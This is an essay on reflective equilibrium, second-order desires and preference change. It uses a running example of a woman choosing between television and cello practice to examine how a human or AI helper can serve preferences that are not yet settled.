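# Reflective equilibrium and metacognition as guides to what a person wants while their preferences are still changing

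## The problem of helping someone who has not settled what they want

Relatives choose treatment for a patient, advisers pick investments for a client, and software decides what a viewer sees next. These helpers are usually instructed to serve the preferences of the person they act for, and much of the research on how to do so assumes that the person already has them. When the preferences are still forming, two ideas may offer some guidance. Reflective equilibrium, from moral philosophy, is the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles agree after reflection. Metacognition, from psychology, is a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking, including their sense of how sure they are.

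Ana, for example, has an assistant, either a friend or a program, that plans her evenings and sees only what she does. She watches television on eight evenings in ten and practises the cello on the other two. The assistant now has to plan next week.

Perhaps Ana prefers television and likes the cello as an occasional change, so two evenings of it are enough for her. If so, a good assistant finds her better programmes and doesn't push her to play the cello more.

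Perhaps she wants to play the cello but doesn't follow through. She gets home tired, watches television because the remote control is nearer than the cello, and by ten o'clock is annoyed with herself. In that case, helping her means doing something she would be grateful for the next day, such as booking a lesson in advance or taking the cello out of its case before she comes in.

She may also still be finding out whether she enjoys playing. She took up the cello in the spring and cannot yet play anything she likes the sound of. In that case, the assistant should keep both activities easy to try, perhaps by moving practice to an hour when she is fresh, and should hold off on selling the cello or paying for a year of lessons.

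Help that suits one of these possible Anas can harm another. Booking lessons for a contented viewer amounts to nagging, and filling a beginner's week with drama series may end her experiment before she has learned anything from it. Waiting will not show the assistant which Ana it is helping. If she watches television on eighty evenings out of a hundred, that fits a steady taste for television and a steady habit of lapsing equally well. It would be evidence against her still finding out what she wants only if the assistant assumed that people finish finding out by a certain time.

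### What she chooses and what is good for her

A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person based only on their choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference this way, without reference to mental states. The proposal was very influential at the time, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed him, and most now seem to treat preferences as something in the mind.

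Software has revived the idea. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that recommender systems infer tastes from past behaviour, and that the industry has widely abandoned systems that include users' own ratings because those systems predict behaviour less well. But Ana doesn't need a prediction of her behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

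Another problem with "Do what she chooses" is that the assistant influences what Ana chooses. If it takes her television evenings as a preference and lines up more television, she will probably watch more. Choosing may also change what she wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as Ana's is if she is still finding out what she wants. In that case, her choices are poor evidence of what she wants and are unusually likely to change it.

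The assistant could ask Ana what she wants, but people do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question affects the answer. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a medical treatment when its outcomes were described in terms of survival rather than mortality, although the probabilities were identical. And if Ana is still finding out what she wants, she can only honestly answer that she doesn't know.

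The rival instruction, "do what is good for her", requires a standard of what is good. The assistant might use its own standard, on which music is worthier than television, but that would replace her judgement with its own. A more respectful standard is her considered preference, meaning what she would still want after adequate information and reflection. Philosophers who identify a good life with getting what one prefers usually mean preferences refined in some such way, not just any preference.

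Franklin and colleagues list the typical conditions for such idealised preferences (rational reflection, full information, no pressure, enough time) but object that the conditions are not neutral. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Ana might trust how she felt halfway through a slow movement more than anything she concluded at her desk, and a cool review of the evidence would then be the wrong test for her. So the assistant needs to know something about how Ana regards her own preferences before it can work out what idealising them would mean.

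A person may also have no considered preference to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sorts gaps in a person's preferences by whether, and in how many ways, they could close. If Ana would love playing after a year's practice, and any sensible route would lead her there, her gap can close in only one way. But she might come to prefer playing if she joined a quartet, or television if her friends all followed the same series, and be content either way. Or the gap might never close, because she has no common measure for the ease of watching television and the satisfaction of learning a piece well. "What she would want on reflection" has a single answer only in the first case.

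This limits Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's libertarian paternalism, the best-known compromise between the two instructions. On this view, a helper may steer people without coercion or material incentives, as long as the steering serves goals they already have. That works tolerably well if Ana wants to play but lapses, because she supplies the goal, but if she is still finding out what she wants, she doesn't yet have a goal for the helper to serve.

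### Two proposed answers

The philosopher John Rawls made reflective equilibrium central to his theory of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines the method as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory. Ana might judge that "that hour with the Bach was worth it" but also hold the principle that "evenings are for rest"; she would revise either until they agreed. A helper who adopts this standard aims at what she would want at the end of the process, regardless of what she did this week. Philosophers developed the method mainly for moral and political questions, and it is not obvious that it also suits personal choices such as how to spend an evening.

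Metacognition offers the helper a more readily available clue, because people usually have some sense of how likely a choice is to be right. If Ana feels sure when she switches on the television, that is some reason to think her taste has settled, but it may not have if she feels she might as well have done the other thing. A helper who could detect that feeling would know something that the tally of evenings leaves out. Low confidence still wouldn't show which way her preference will settle, and experiments are needed to test whether it shows that a preference is unsettled at all.

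The two ideas fit together imperfectly. Rawls allowed people to set aside, at the outset, judgements they made with hesitation or little confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be given up during reflection but gives no reason to dismiss it beforehand. Ana's case supports Raz, because her inkling that she might be a cellist is faint, and if she discards faint judgements at the outset, she has little besides television left to reflect on.

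Besides confidence, people also use "metacognition" to mean second-order preference, a preference about which of one's preferences to have or to act on. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), is the classic statement of the idea. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and someone can have one without wanting to act on the desire it is about. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand it, but have no wish to take it. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a "second-order volition", and he thinks the capacity for such volitions is essential to being a person.

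Frankfurt illustrates the point with three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He sides with the desire to refrain and tries everything he can think of, but succumbs every time. The "wanton" addict may feel the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would restore the craving if it began to fade. All three take the drug, so an observer who counted only the doses would have the same record for each. Similarly, Ana's assistant has the same record of ten evenings whichever version of Ana it is working for.

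If Ana wants to play the cello but lapses, she mildly resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If she is still finding out what she wants, she may be closer to a case he treats more briefly, a person whose second-order desires conflict. Until they resolve the conflict, such a person is in danger of having no preference about which desire should move them. Frankfurt thinks the severe form is ruinous because it either paralyses the will or leaves it to operate without the person's participation. A beginner's conflict about the cello need not be that serious, but an assistant still cannot side with the person Ana wants to be if she has not yet decided who that is.

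Doubt about what one wants and a second-order preference to want something else can each occur without the other, and they call for different help. Ana can be sure that she wants to watch television tonight and wish that she didn't, in which case she could use help resisting it. She can also be content with all her desires but not know which evening she would enjoy more. Then she needs chances to try things, and help with resisting would push her towards a commitment she has never made.

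Second-order preferences have no automatic authority either. Frankfurt grants that a person may form them capriciously and without serious thought, so they are not always well considered. Ana may wish she loved the cello only because her mother loved it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one.

### What the helper assumes

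A helper who reasons from behaviour to preferences starts with assumptions of its own. One is its prior: the probabilities it gives to the various preferences a person might have, before it has seen that person do anything. If Ana's assistant has come from a thousand households in which most people with a cello in the cupboard were happier watching television, it leans towards television before her first evening. The other is its human model, the assumption about how preferences produce behaviour, including errors and learning. The helper then considers the different people Ana might be, asks how readily each would have produced these ten evenings, and weighs the answers by how plausible it found each person to begin with. (The calculation itself belongs with the mathematical results.)

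A very common model of human choice, noisy optimality, assumes that a person knows what is best for them and chooses it most often, with random slips. Unless the model also allows for a taste for variety, it treats the eight evenings as showing Ana's preference and the two with the cello as slips. "Slip" is an odd description of an evening on which she fetched an instrument, tuned it and played for an hour. The model also fits lapses badly, because it assumes errors are random, while a tired person's errors all favour the sofa.

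Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for temptation. Its simulated agents walk around a small grid to find somewhere to eat, and may give a nearby treat so much weight that they choose it over a better meal further away. One agent takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way. Another donut shop is slightly closer to the start, so the agent's route is evidence that it did not set out for donuts but gave in to temptation.

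In another case, an agent ate donuts on two of three outings and went to the cafe on the other. The model put the probability that this agent preferred the cafe at 0.59. From the same choices, a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. The 0.59 is not far above even, and it rises when the modellers assign a lower prior probability to a very error-prone agent, so it partly reflects the prior rather than the agent's choices. Ana's assistant has even less to go on, because it sees how her evenings end up but not how she got there.

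Human onlookers reason in a similar way. When the researchers showed people the detour to the donut shop, participants gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the agent had given in to temptation. However, they had already seen outings that suggested the agent liked the cafe, and the agent was imaginary. The result is evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't establish how often they are right about a real diner.

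Adding temptation to the model still leaves out the possibility that Ana is finding out what she likes. The agents in this model can be wrong about whether a shop is open, but they know how much they would like the food. If a helper's model of people doesn't allow for someone who is unsure of her own tastes, the helper has in effect given that possibility a probability of zero, and observing her for more evenings will not raise it.

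The same gap appears in assistance games, which are formal models of a helper serving a person whose preferences it cannot see directly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual set-up, in which the human knows the objective and the robot does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ between rounds, but their sequence is fixed before play begins. The assistant therefore cannot affect how they change, and the human acts in each round on a preference she already has. These simplifications are reasonable for many purposes, but an assistant that relied on them would have to treat Ana's trying things out as either taste or error, and would ignore its own influence on her. Kanwal and Tran want to make that influence the central problem, so that a helper is responsible for how a person's preferences develop under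 its care as well as for whether it satisfies them. They are proposing a framework, and much depends on which developments one counts as good.

That last question calls for philosophical argument, which bears on what a helper should aim at and which stage of a changing person should count. Mathematical results can establish how much any helper could learn from behaviour alone and what has to come from the prior. Simulations show how a helper with given assumptions fares with a learner whose true preferences the programmer knows, though no one has that knowledge of a real person. Experiments with people can test whether low confidence marks a preference that is likely to move, and whether people stand by their choices after reconsidering them. Only studies of actual relatives, doctors and AI systems can show how often helpers get it right in practice and in which direction they err.

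## Philosophical argument: reflective equilibrium as the standard

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to explain what justifies a rule of inference, such as the rule by which people who have seen only green emeralds expect the next one to be green. He argued that people amend a rule when it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. He thought that the rules and inferences that survive this process justify each other, and that there was nothing further to appeal to. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Goodman with the first version of the method, and Rawls with naming it and introducing it into ethics.

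In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls had already proposed starting from the moral judgements of people who have ordinary intelligence and knowledge, can imagine other people's interests, have looked into the case, do not stand to gain from the verdict, and feel certain of it. The theorist then looks for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdicts.

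The procedure had its familiar form by the time Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person first keeps only the judgements they made when they were able to judge well, were in a fit state to do so and wanted to get the answer right. They then propose principles that account for these judgements and extend to new cases. Where principles and judgements conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing, and repeat this until nothing needs changing. Any judgement can be revised, and Rawls called even his firmest convictions, such as his opposition to religious intolerance, "provisional fixed points".

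A person reaches a narrow equilibrium when they find principles that fit their initial judgements, apart from a few irregularities that they smooth out. Because this mostly tidies what they already thought, Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured a wide equilibrium, which Daniels set out in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). To reach it, the person must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider everything relevant, and settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

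Daniels added that background theories need some support beyond the judgements that the principles already rest on. Suppose Ana defends "weeknights are for rest" with the theory that she naturally needs a lot of rest, and her only evidence is that she thinks her evenings on the sofa are well spent. The principle already rests on that judgement, so the theory gives it no further support. Her assistant would make the same mistake if it inferred from eight evenings of television that she was "a television person" and then cited her personality as a reason to line up more television.

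### From moral judgements to preferences

Rawls and Daniels were writing about justice. Each step needs some adjustment when the question is what Ana wants to do with her evenings.

The first difficulty is deciding which judgements to filter out. Ana thinks more clearly on a Sunday afternoon than at ten on a Tuesday night when she is annoyed with herself, so she might reasonably give more weight to her Sunday views. But Rawls also excluded the judgements of people who stand to gain or lose by them. That makes sense for a juror, but it would exclude everything Ana thinks about her own evenings. The nearest equivalent for preferences is to leave out whatever she says to please somebody, such as the enthusiasm she shows when her mother asks about the cello. A beginner has good reason to do without Rawls's filter for confidence, which Raz objected to.

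Next she looks for a principle. "Weeknights are for rest" covers the television and her view that work email should stay closed after dinner. "Weeknights are for getting better at something" covers the practice, the lessons and also the email. Moral philosophers look for principles partly because treating like cases differently seems unjust, but Ana has no comparable obligation to treat Tuesday like Wednesday. She may want the cello one night and a film the next because she enjoys the change, and a principle that ruled this out would misdescribe her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium discusses a version of the method without principles, in which people make their half-formed views explicit, notice where they conflict and revise some of them. This version is controversial in ethics, but it seems better suited to planning an evening.

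Preferences are also harder to revise than philosophical judgements. A philosopher who accepts an argument for a principle can often bring herself to accept what follows from it, but arguments do not change what people like so readily. The philosopher David Lewis held that there is no real equilibrium if a theory conflicts with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room". By that standard, Ana has not reached equilibrium if she concludes that she should prefer the cello but still finds scales boring.

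To widen the equilibrium, she could find out how long adult beginners usually take to enjoy playing, and consider principles that had not occurred to her, such as keeping weeknights free for friends. But she would have to practise for some months to learn whether she will love the cello once she can play something she likes the sound of. For someone who is still finding out what she wants, reflection has to include trying things, which takes time and money and may change her.

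The entry also says that a principle or theory affects the equilibrium only if the person reflecting comes to accept it. An assistant can give Ana facts and arguments, but it can't finish the process for her. If it sees only what she does, it doesn't even have the judgements the process starts from, because a record of ten evenings doesn't include her judgements about them.

### Scoring an equilibrium

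Critics have long complained that "coherence" and "equilibrium" are metaphors. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a formal model that a computer can run. A person in the model has commitments (the sentences they accept) and a theory (a consistent set of principles). All the sentences come from a fixed pool with fixed logical links between them.

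Their main example has seven sentences with no particular content, two of which imply or rule out most of the others. We can make them about Ana's evenings. The two candidate principles contradict each other, and they relate to five particular judgements as follows.

| Ana's judgement | "Weeknights are for rest" | "Weeknights are for getting better at something" |
|---|---|---|
| An early night beats a late one | implies it | leaves it open |
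| A drama series is a good use of a Tuesday | implies it | implies the opposite |
| Work email should stay closed after dinner | implies it | implies it |
| Practising when tired is worth it | implies the opposite | implies it |
| Cello lessons are worth the money | leaves it open | implies it |

Ana starts out accepting all five judgements and neither principle. Her views are consistent, but no single principle accounts for them all. The model scores any combination of commitments and theory on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

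- *Account* is how well the theory matches her commitments. Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which she has no view. Divide the total by seven, the number of sentences, then square the result and subtract it from 1.
- *Systematicity* is higher when few principles settle many questions. Take the number of principles minus one, divide by the number of sentences the theory settles, square the result and subtract it from 1.
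- *Faithfulness* is how much of her starting position she has kept. Count 1 for each starting commitment she has dropped or reversed, divide by seven, square the result and subtract it from 1.

Because of the squaring, small shortfalls lower the score only a little, and larger ones lower it disproportionately more. In the main example, the overall score is 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

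Suppose Ana ends up with the single principle that weeknights are for getting better at something, and accepts exactly what follows from it. Account is 1 because her commitments and theory match, and systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle. She has turned against the drama series and no longer has a view on early nights, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or 0.918. The total is 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.092 = 0.992.

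She might instead keep "an early night beats a late one" as a second principle. Account is still 1. Two principles now settle all seven sentences, so systematicity falls to 1 − (1/7)², or 0.980. She has given up only her starting judgement about the drama series, so faithfulness rises to 0.980 as well. The total is 0.35 + 0.539 + 0.098 = 0.987.

| End state | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
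|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting better at something | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| Getting better at something, plus early nights | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |

By this calculation, Ana should give up her view on early nights to get a neater theory. But the single principle wins only if systematicity has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. It loses if systematicity is weighted at 0.45 and faithfulness at 0.20, with account still at 0.35. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself, the topic or the person should determine the weights. Scientists and moral philosophers have reasons to value simplicity, but it is hard to see what mistake Ana would be making if she wanted to improve at something and also liked early nights. So a helper who applied the model to preferences should probably give systematicity much less weight.

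The simulated person reaches an end state by alternately choosing the best-scoring theory for the current commitments and the best-scoring commitments for the current theory. Ana starts with five judgements, and the first theory chosen for them is "getting better at something" plus early nights. She then accepts everything this theory implies, which means rejecting the drama series. In the next round she drops early nights, first as a principle and then as a commitment, and the process stops at the state that scored 0.992.

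But at the first move, "Weeknights are for rest" plus "cello lessons are worth the money" scores just as well, and the program chooses between the tied options at random. If it picks rest, Ana ends up with rest as her only principle, rejects practising when tired, and no longer holds a view on lessons. That state also scores 0.992. So from the same starting judgements, Ana could end up either playing the cello or watching television, depending on a random choice.

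A small change in the starting judgements breaks the tie. If Ana begins by thinking that practising when tired is *not* worth it, and everything else stays the same, rest is the only best-scoring outcome. As a beginner, she is likely to be unsure about that judgement. The model cannot represent her uncertainty because it counts every commitment equally, although Beisbart and colleagues say that weighting commitments by strength would be a straightforward addition.

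### What the simulations show about convergence

The process in the model always ends. No move can lower the score and there are only finitely many combinations, so it eventually reaches one that neither move can improve. The proof requires a fixed pool of sentences, but a real person's pool keeps growing. For example, if a friend invited Ana to join a quartet, she would have something new to consider.

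The process can also stop short of the best state, because each move adjusts only the commitments or only the theory. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points on the seven-sentence example, and 95% of the runs ended at a best-scoring state. In three-quarters of those, the commitments also matched the theory exactly, which the researchers call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random across their four worked cases, 88% of the runs ended at a best-scoring state.

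Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to test the objection that people who reflect may all end up in different places. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical links and gave each two different sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 cases. He changed the weights to 0.55 for account and 0.35 for systematicity to make full equilibria more common, but only 13,621 cases, just over half, reached one. In 10,440 of those, the starting commitments could lead to only one full equilibrium. The others, about a quarter, could lead to two or more, and which one they reached depended on chance, as it did for Ana.

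Different starting points mattered more. In 2,444 pairs, each set of starting commitments led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two sets led to the same one in only 648 of those pairs. Freivogel meant each pair to represent two people, but it could equally represent Ana reflecting in May and again in October. The comparison probably exaggerates how much her two equilibria would differ, because his starting points were random and hers would have a lot in common. He found that more similar starting points tended to produce more similar outcomes.

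Reflection still brought positions closer together. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, the share with compatible views, meaning one person could hold both sets without contradiction, rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards. The starting figure is low partly because a set of commitments that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with everything. Freivogel also ran all 2,186 possible starting points through each of 30 sets of links. For each set, they typically led to only about 22 different full equilibria, but every sentence in the pool was accepted in at least one of those equilibria and rejected in another. Reflection of this kind would rule out most combinations of views about Ana's evenings without ruling out either the cello or the television.

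Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model in which every individual is sure to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. They declined to draw any general conclusion about performance because the results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

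These percentages don't estimate how often a real person's reflection would settle in one place. The original model probably understates path dependence, the tendency for where reflection ends to depend on where it starts and the order in which ideas come up. The simulated person compares every possible theory at each step, so chance affects the outcome only when theories tie. Real people consider a few ideas at a time, and the ones they happen to meet first may determine which others they look for.

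### What an improved Ana would want

Several writers have tried to define a person's good as what an improved version of that person would want, without using agreement between judgements and principles as the test. They differ over what to improve and whose life the improved person is choosing for.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making a rational choice. This definition is close to what an assistant would mean by Ana's considered preference. It works well if Ana watches television only because she is tired, but it offers no guidance if careful reasoning leaves her torn.

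In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and when they matter. Brandt counted only the desires that survive this process as rational. If Ana wants to play only because she thinks it would please her mother, and her mother doesn't mind either way, dwelling on that fact might make the desire fade. Brandt wanted the test to rely on facts alone, without judgments about what is worth wanting. He also criticized reflective equilibrium, arguing that believing something strongly at the outset is no reason to think it credible, so making one's beliefs agree could produce a coherent fiction.

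In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton treats the improved self as an adviser. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. The difference between what the improved self would want for itself and what it would want for the actual self matters for beginners. If Ana knew everything about the cello, she might long to play the Bach suites, but she would hardly want her present self, who has been playing since the spring, to start with them.

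Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extended the idea to humanity as a whole. He suggested that a very powerful AI system should work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky called unpredictability about where a person's wishes would end up "spread", and wanted the system to be more reluctant to act where spread was high. For Ana's assistant, that would mean leaving her evenings largely alone for now, since nobody can yet predict where her wishes will settle.

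A more recent proposal applies wide reflective equilibrium to the written principles that developers give to AI systems. In Constitutional AI, one way of training language models, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit such principles. Under the proposal, developers would also revise the principles when the resulting answers seemed wrong, and would make the process open enough for others to accept the result as legitimate. This is an argument by analogy, and its proponents acknowledge that a language model may not understand principles as a person does. Even if the process worked perfectly, it would give developers principles they could defend for AI systems in general, and the assistant would still have to find out what Ana wants.

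### Bad starting points

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that nothing in the method stops someone from starting with a terrible judgement and keeping it. Their example is the belief that morality requires people to kill at random. Someone could hold that belief calmly, sincerely and with nothing to gain, so it would pass Rawls's filter. The person could then make the belief consistent with their other views by changing enough of those views.

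Defenders reply that the objection works best against narrow equilibrium. In the wide version, the belief would have to survive every relevant argument and theory, and filtering it out beforehand would mean deciding moral questions before thinking about them. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* goes further, arguing that the method can secure reasonable commitments without Rawls's filter. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon concedes that someone may search conscientiously for equilibrium and still not be justified in the principles they reach. That seems right, but it means that equilibrium alone isn't enough to justify a view.

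When reflective equilibrium is applied to preferences, the worrying inputs are usually ordinary beliefs. Suppose a teacher told Ana when she was nine that she had no ear for music, and she has believed it ever since. She now thinks that lessons would be wasted on her, that practice is for talented people and that her evenings are best spent resting. These judgements fit together well, so a narrow equilibrium would only make them firmer. Evidence that many adults with no early promise learn to play could unsettle them, but only if somebody brought it up. The defence of wide equilibrium assumes that a person considers all the relevant theory, but a busy person considers very little of it. A helper following this standard would have to look for facts that might change Ana's mind, without choosing only those that favoured its own view.

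Some critics think the defence proves too much. Any complaint about the method, such as that emotion distorts people's judgements, can become another consideration to weigh within it, which led Peter Singer to call it "close to vacuous". Scanlon accepts most of the charge but points out that the method still rules some things out, including the idea that some class of judgements is justified in advance. This is a practical problem for a helper, because the instruction to consider everything relevant and make it agree is compatible with almost any plan for Ana's week.

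### One adviser for many lives

Ideal-self accounts also face a problem, because Ana's improved self could advise her well only if it knew what each of the lives open to her is like from the inside. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that a single self could know this. A description may not convey what a life is like, so the adviser would have to experience it, but the experience of some lives depends on not knowing the alternatives. For example, someone who has sampled many ways of living cannot experience an Amish life the way a person who has known no other does.

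The adviser might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel found this no more convincing, partly because the adviser's judgment of a life could depend on the order in which the memories returned. He also worried that a vastly improved self might see an ordinary life much as most people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

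Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that people appreciate a life through their own character and concerns, and that anyone who had taken on the perspectives of every possible Ana would no longer have Ana's. It is then unclear why Ana should listen to that person.

These objections are strongest when the choice would greatly change the person making it, as moving to a religious community would. Ana is comparing two ways of spending a Tuesday. She can try both within a few months, remember what each was like and still be recognisably herself, so she doesn't need an adviser who has lived every life. The objections would matter much more if she were deciding whether to leave her job for a conservatoire. Defenders of ideal selves can also require only the information relevant to the decision, but then someone has to decide what is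 relevant.

### Many endpoints, and the choice between them

Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the result could depend on the starting judgements and the course of reflection. This may be tolerable for a theory of justification. Scanlon suggests going back to the point where two lines of thought diverged and asking which step now seems better. If both still seem sound, he would conclude that both views are equally justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that someone who knows about order and framing effects can try to correct for them, but it cites an experiment in which expertise and reflection did not protect professional philosophers from these effects.

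A helper sometimes has to act before anyone knows which endpoint a person will reach, but it can at least look for what the endpoints share. In both of Ana's best-scoring states in the formal model, she keeps work email closed after dinner, so an assistant could safely act on that before anyone knew whether she would become a cellist. It would have much less reason to cancel her lessons, because only one of the two endpoints supports that. It also has to remember that booking a lesson may help determine which endpoint she reaches.

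A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to choose the idealisation. Critics of ideal-self accounts have examined three ways to choose it, and all three have problems.

One option is to pick a procedure that Ana doesn't need to endorse, and full information is the obvious candidate. But Ana could know all the facts and still not know how to weigh ease against achievement. If the helper adds that the ideal Ana should be calm, imaginative or consistent, it is making the kind of value judgement that Franklin and colleagues objected to.

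Another option is to use the procedure that Ana herself favours now. This respects her, but she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about the cello, or she may be mistaken about the right way to do it. If she trusts only what she thinks at her desk and discovers that this would lead her to give up music altogether, she might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with her method. It isn't obvious why her opinions about method should always outrank her feelings about music.

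The remaining option, using the procedure she would choose after idealisation, is circular. Almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. Ana may be grateful for the lessons after a year of them, but she may be just as grateful for excellent drama after a year of that instead.

Two replies make the problem less serious. First, many reasonable procedures might give similar results, so the choice between them would matter little, though the simulations give no general reason to expect such agreement. Second, some vagueness is harmless. No plausible version of Ana wants to spend her evenings on hold with the gas company, and a helper can act on that without settling what an ideal Ana would be.

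Where the plausible versions of Ana disagree, she would have to choose partly by deciding what sort of person to be. A helper could still tell her what she would probably think after each choice, but those predictions wouldn't determine which choice she should make. Whether the Ana of this week or of next year should have the final say is a separate question.

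## Philosophical argument: which stage of a changing person should count

Suppose Ana practises the cello through the winter and by March would rather play than watch television. She might say she has found out that she loves playing, or that she has come to love it. If she found out, she already had the preference in October, and her assistant could have acted on it then. If she came to love it, she didn't have that preference in October, and the assistant may have helped to create it.

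### Discovery or construction

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people discover their preferences. On his account, people have stable preferences but poor access to them at first, so their early choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and inconsistent. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to match what they preferred all along. A helper who believes this should give Ana's later evenings more weight than her earlier ones and arrange plenty of practice at both activities. Which activity she tries first should not matter much, because any fair trial should lead her to the same answer.

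The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. Kanwal and Tran cite his work for the observation that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Ana might pick television when the assistant offers her a choice of evenings, but pay more for a cello lesson than for a month of drama series. There may be no fact beyond these responses about which she prefers.

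If Slovic is right, the assistant has no neutral way to ask Ana what she wants, because its wording, its defaults and the order of its options all help to create the preference it is asking about. Ana's past choices can also influence what she does now. Kanwal and Tran cite research on sunk costs, in which people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. If the assistant paid for a year of lessons in advance, Ana might still be playing in the summer because of the money, and to an observer that would look the same as a growing love of music.

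John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about the theory of values and agents, borrow from both views. They claim that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them in response to evidence, much as they revise other beliefs. If Ana hates practising while she has flu, she blames the flu and still believes that she enjoys music. This would explain why a change of mind often feels like a discovery. Their view doesn't establish that Ana has a fixed set of values for her beliefs to describe, and Wentworth accepts that this is a separate question.

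The flu is an easy case, but tiredness is harder. If Ana hates practising whenever she is tired, she could conclude either that tiredness interferes with her real taste or that she likes the cello only when she is rested. More evidence about her feelings probably would not settle which is right.

Ana might instead have learned something about the cello and nothing new about herself. Perhaps she would always have liked making a rich, low sound but didn't know she could. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, regard this kind of change as more manageable, because a helper can aim at what the person would prefer if they were better informed. They contrast it with genuine value change, in which a person's informed preferences shift through drift, choice or transformation, so the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. People can even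 set out to change what they value, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better, and Ana may be doing this.

If Ana is constructing a preference, her final preference should depend on which fair route she takes through the winter, whereas if she is discovering one, all fair routes should lead to the same preference. Her assistant can't compare routes to find out which she is doing, because she lives through only one winter. It would be safer for the assistant to assume that she is at least partly constructing her preference. If that assumption is wrong, it will have taken unnecessary care over defaults and the order in which she tries things. If it wrongly assumes discovery, it may shape her tastes and then take the result as proof that it understood her.

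### When the person really changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek longs to be a poet but is doing nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet, he would hate the life.

An assistant that serves Derek's present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it after he comes to hate it, while one that serves the person he would become will leave him as he is, with his greatest ambition unfulfilled. More information would not obviously help, since he wants to be a poet whether or not it makes him happy. This makes his case harder than the ones that ideal-self accounts handle well, such as the dehydrated traveller who craves milk.

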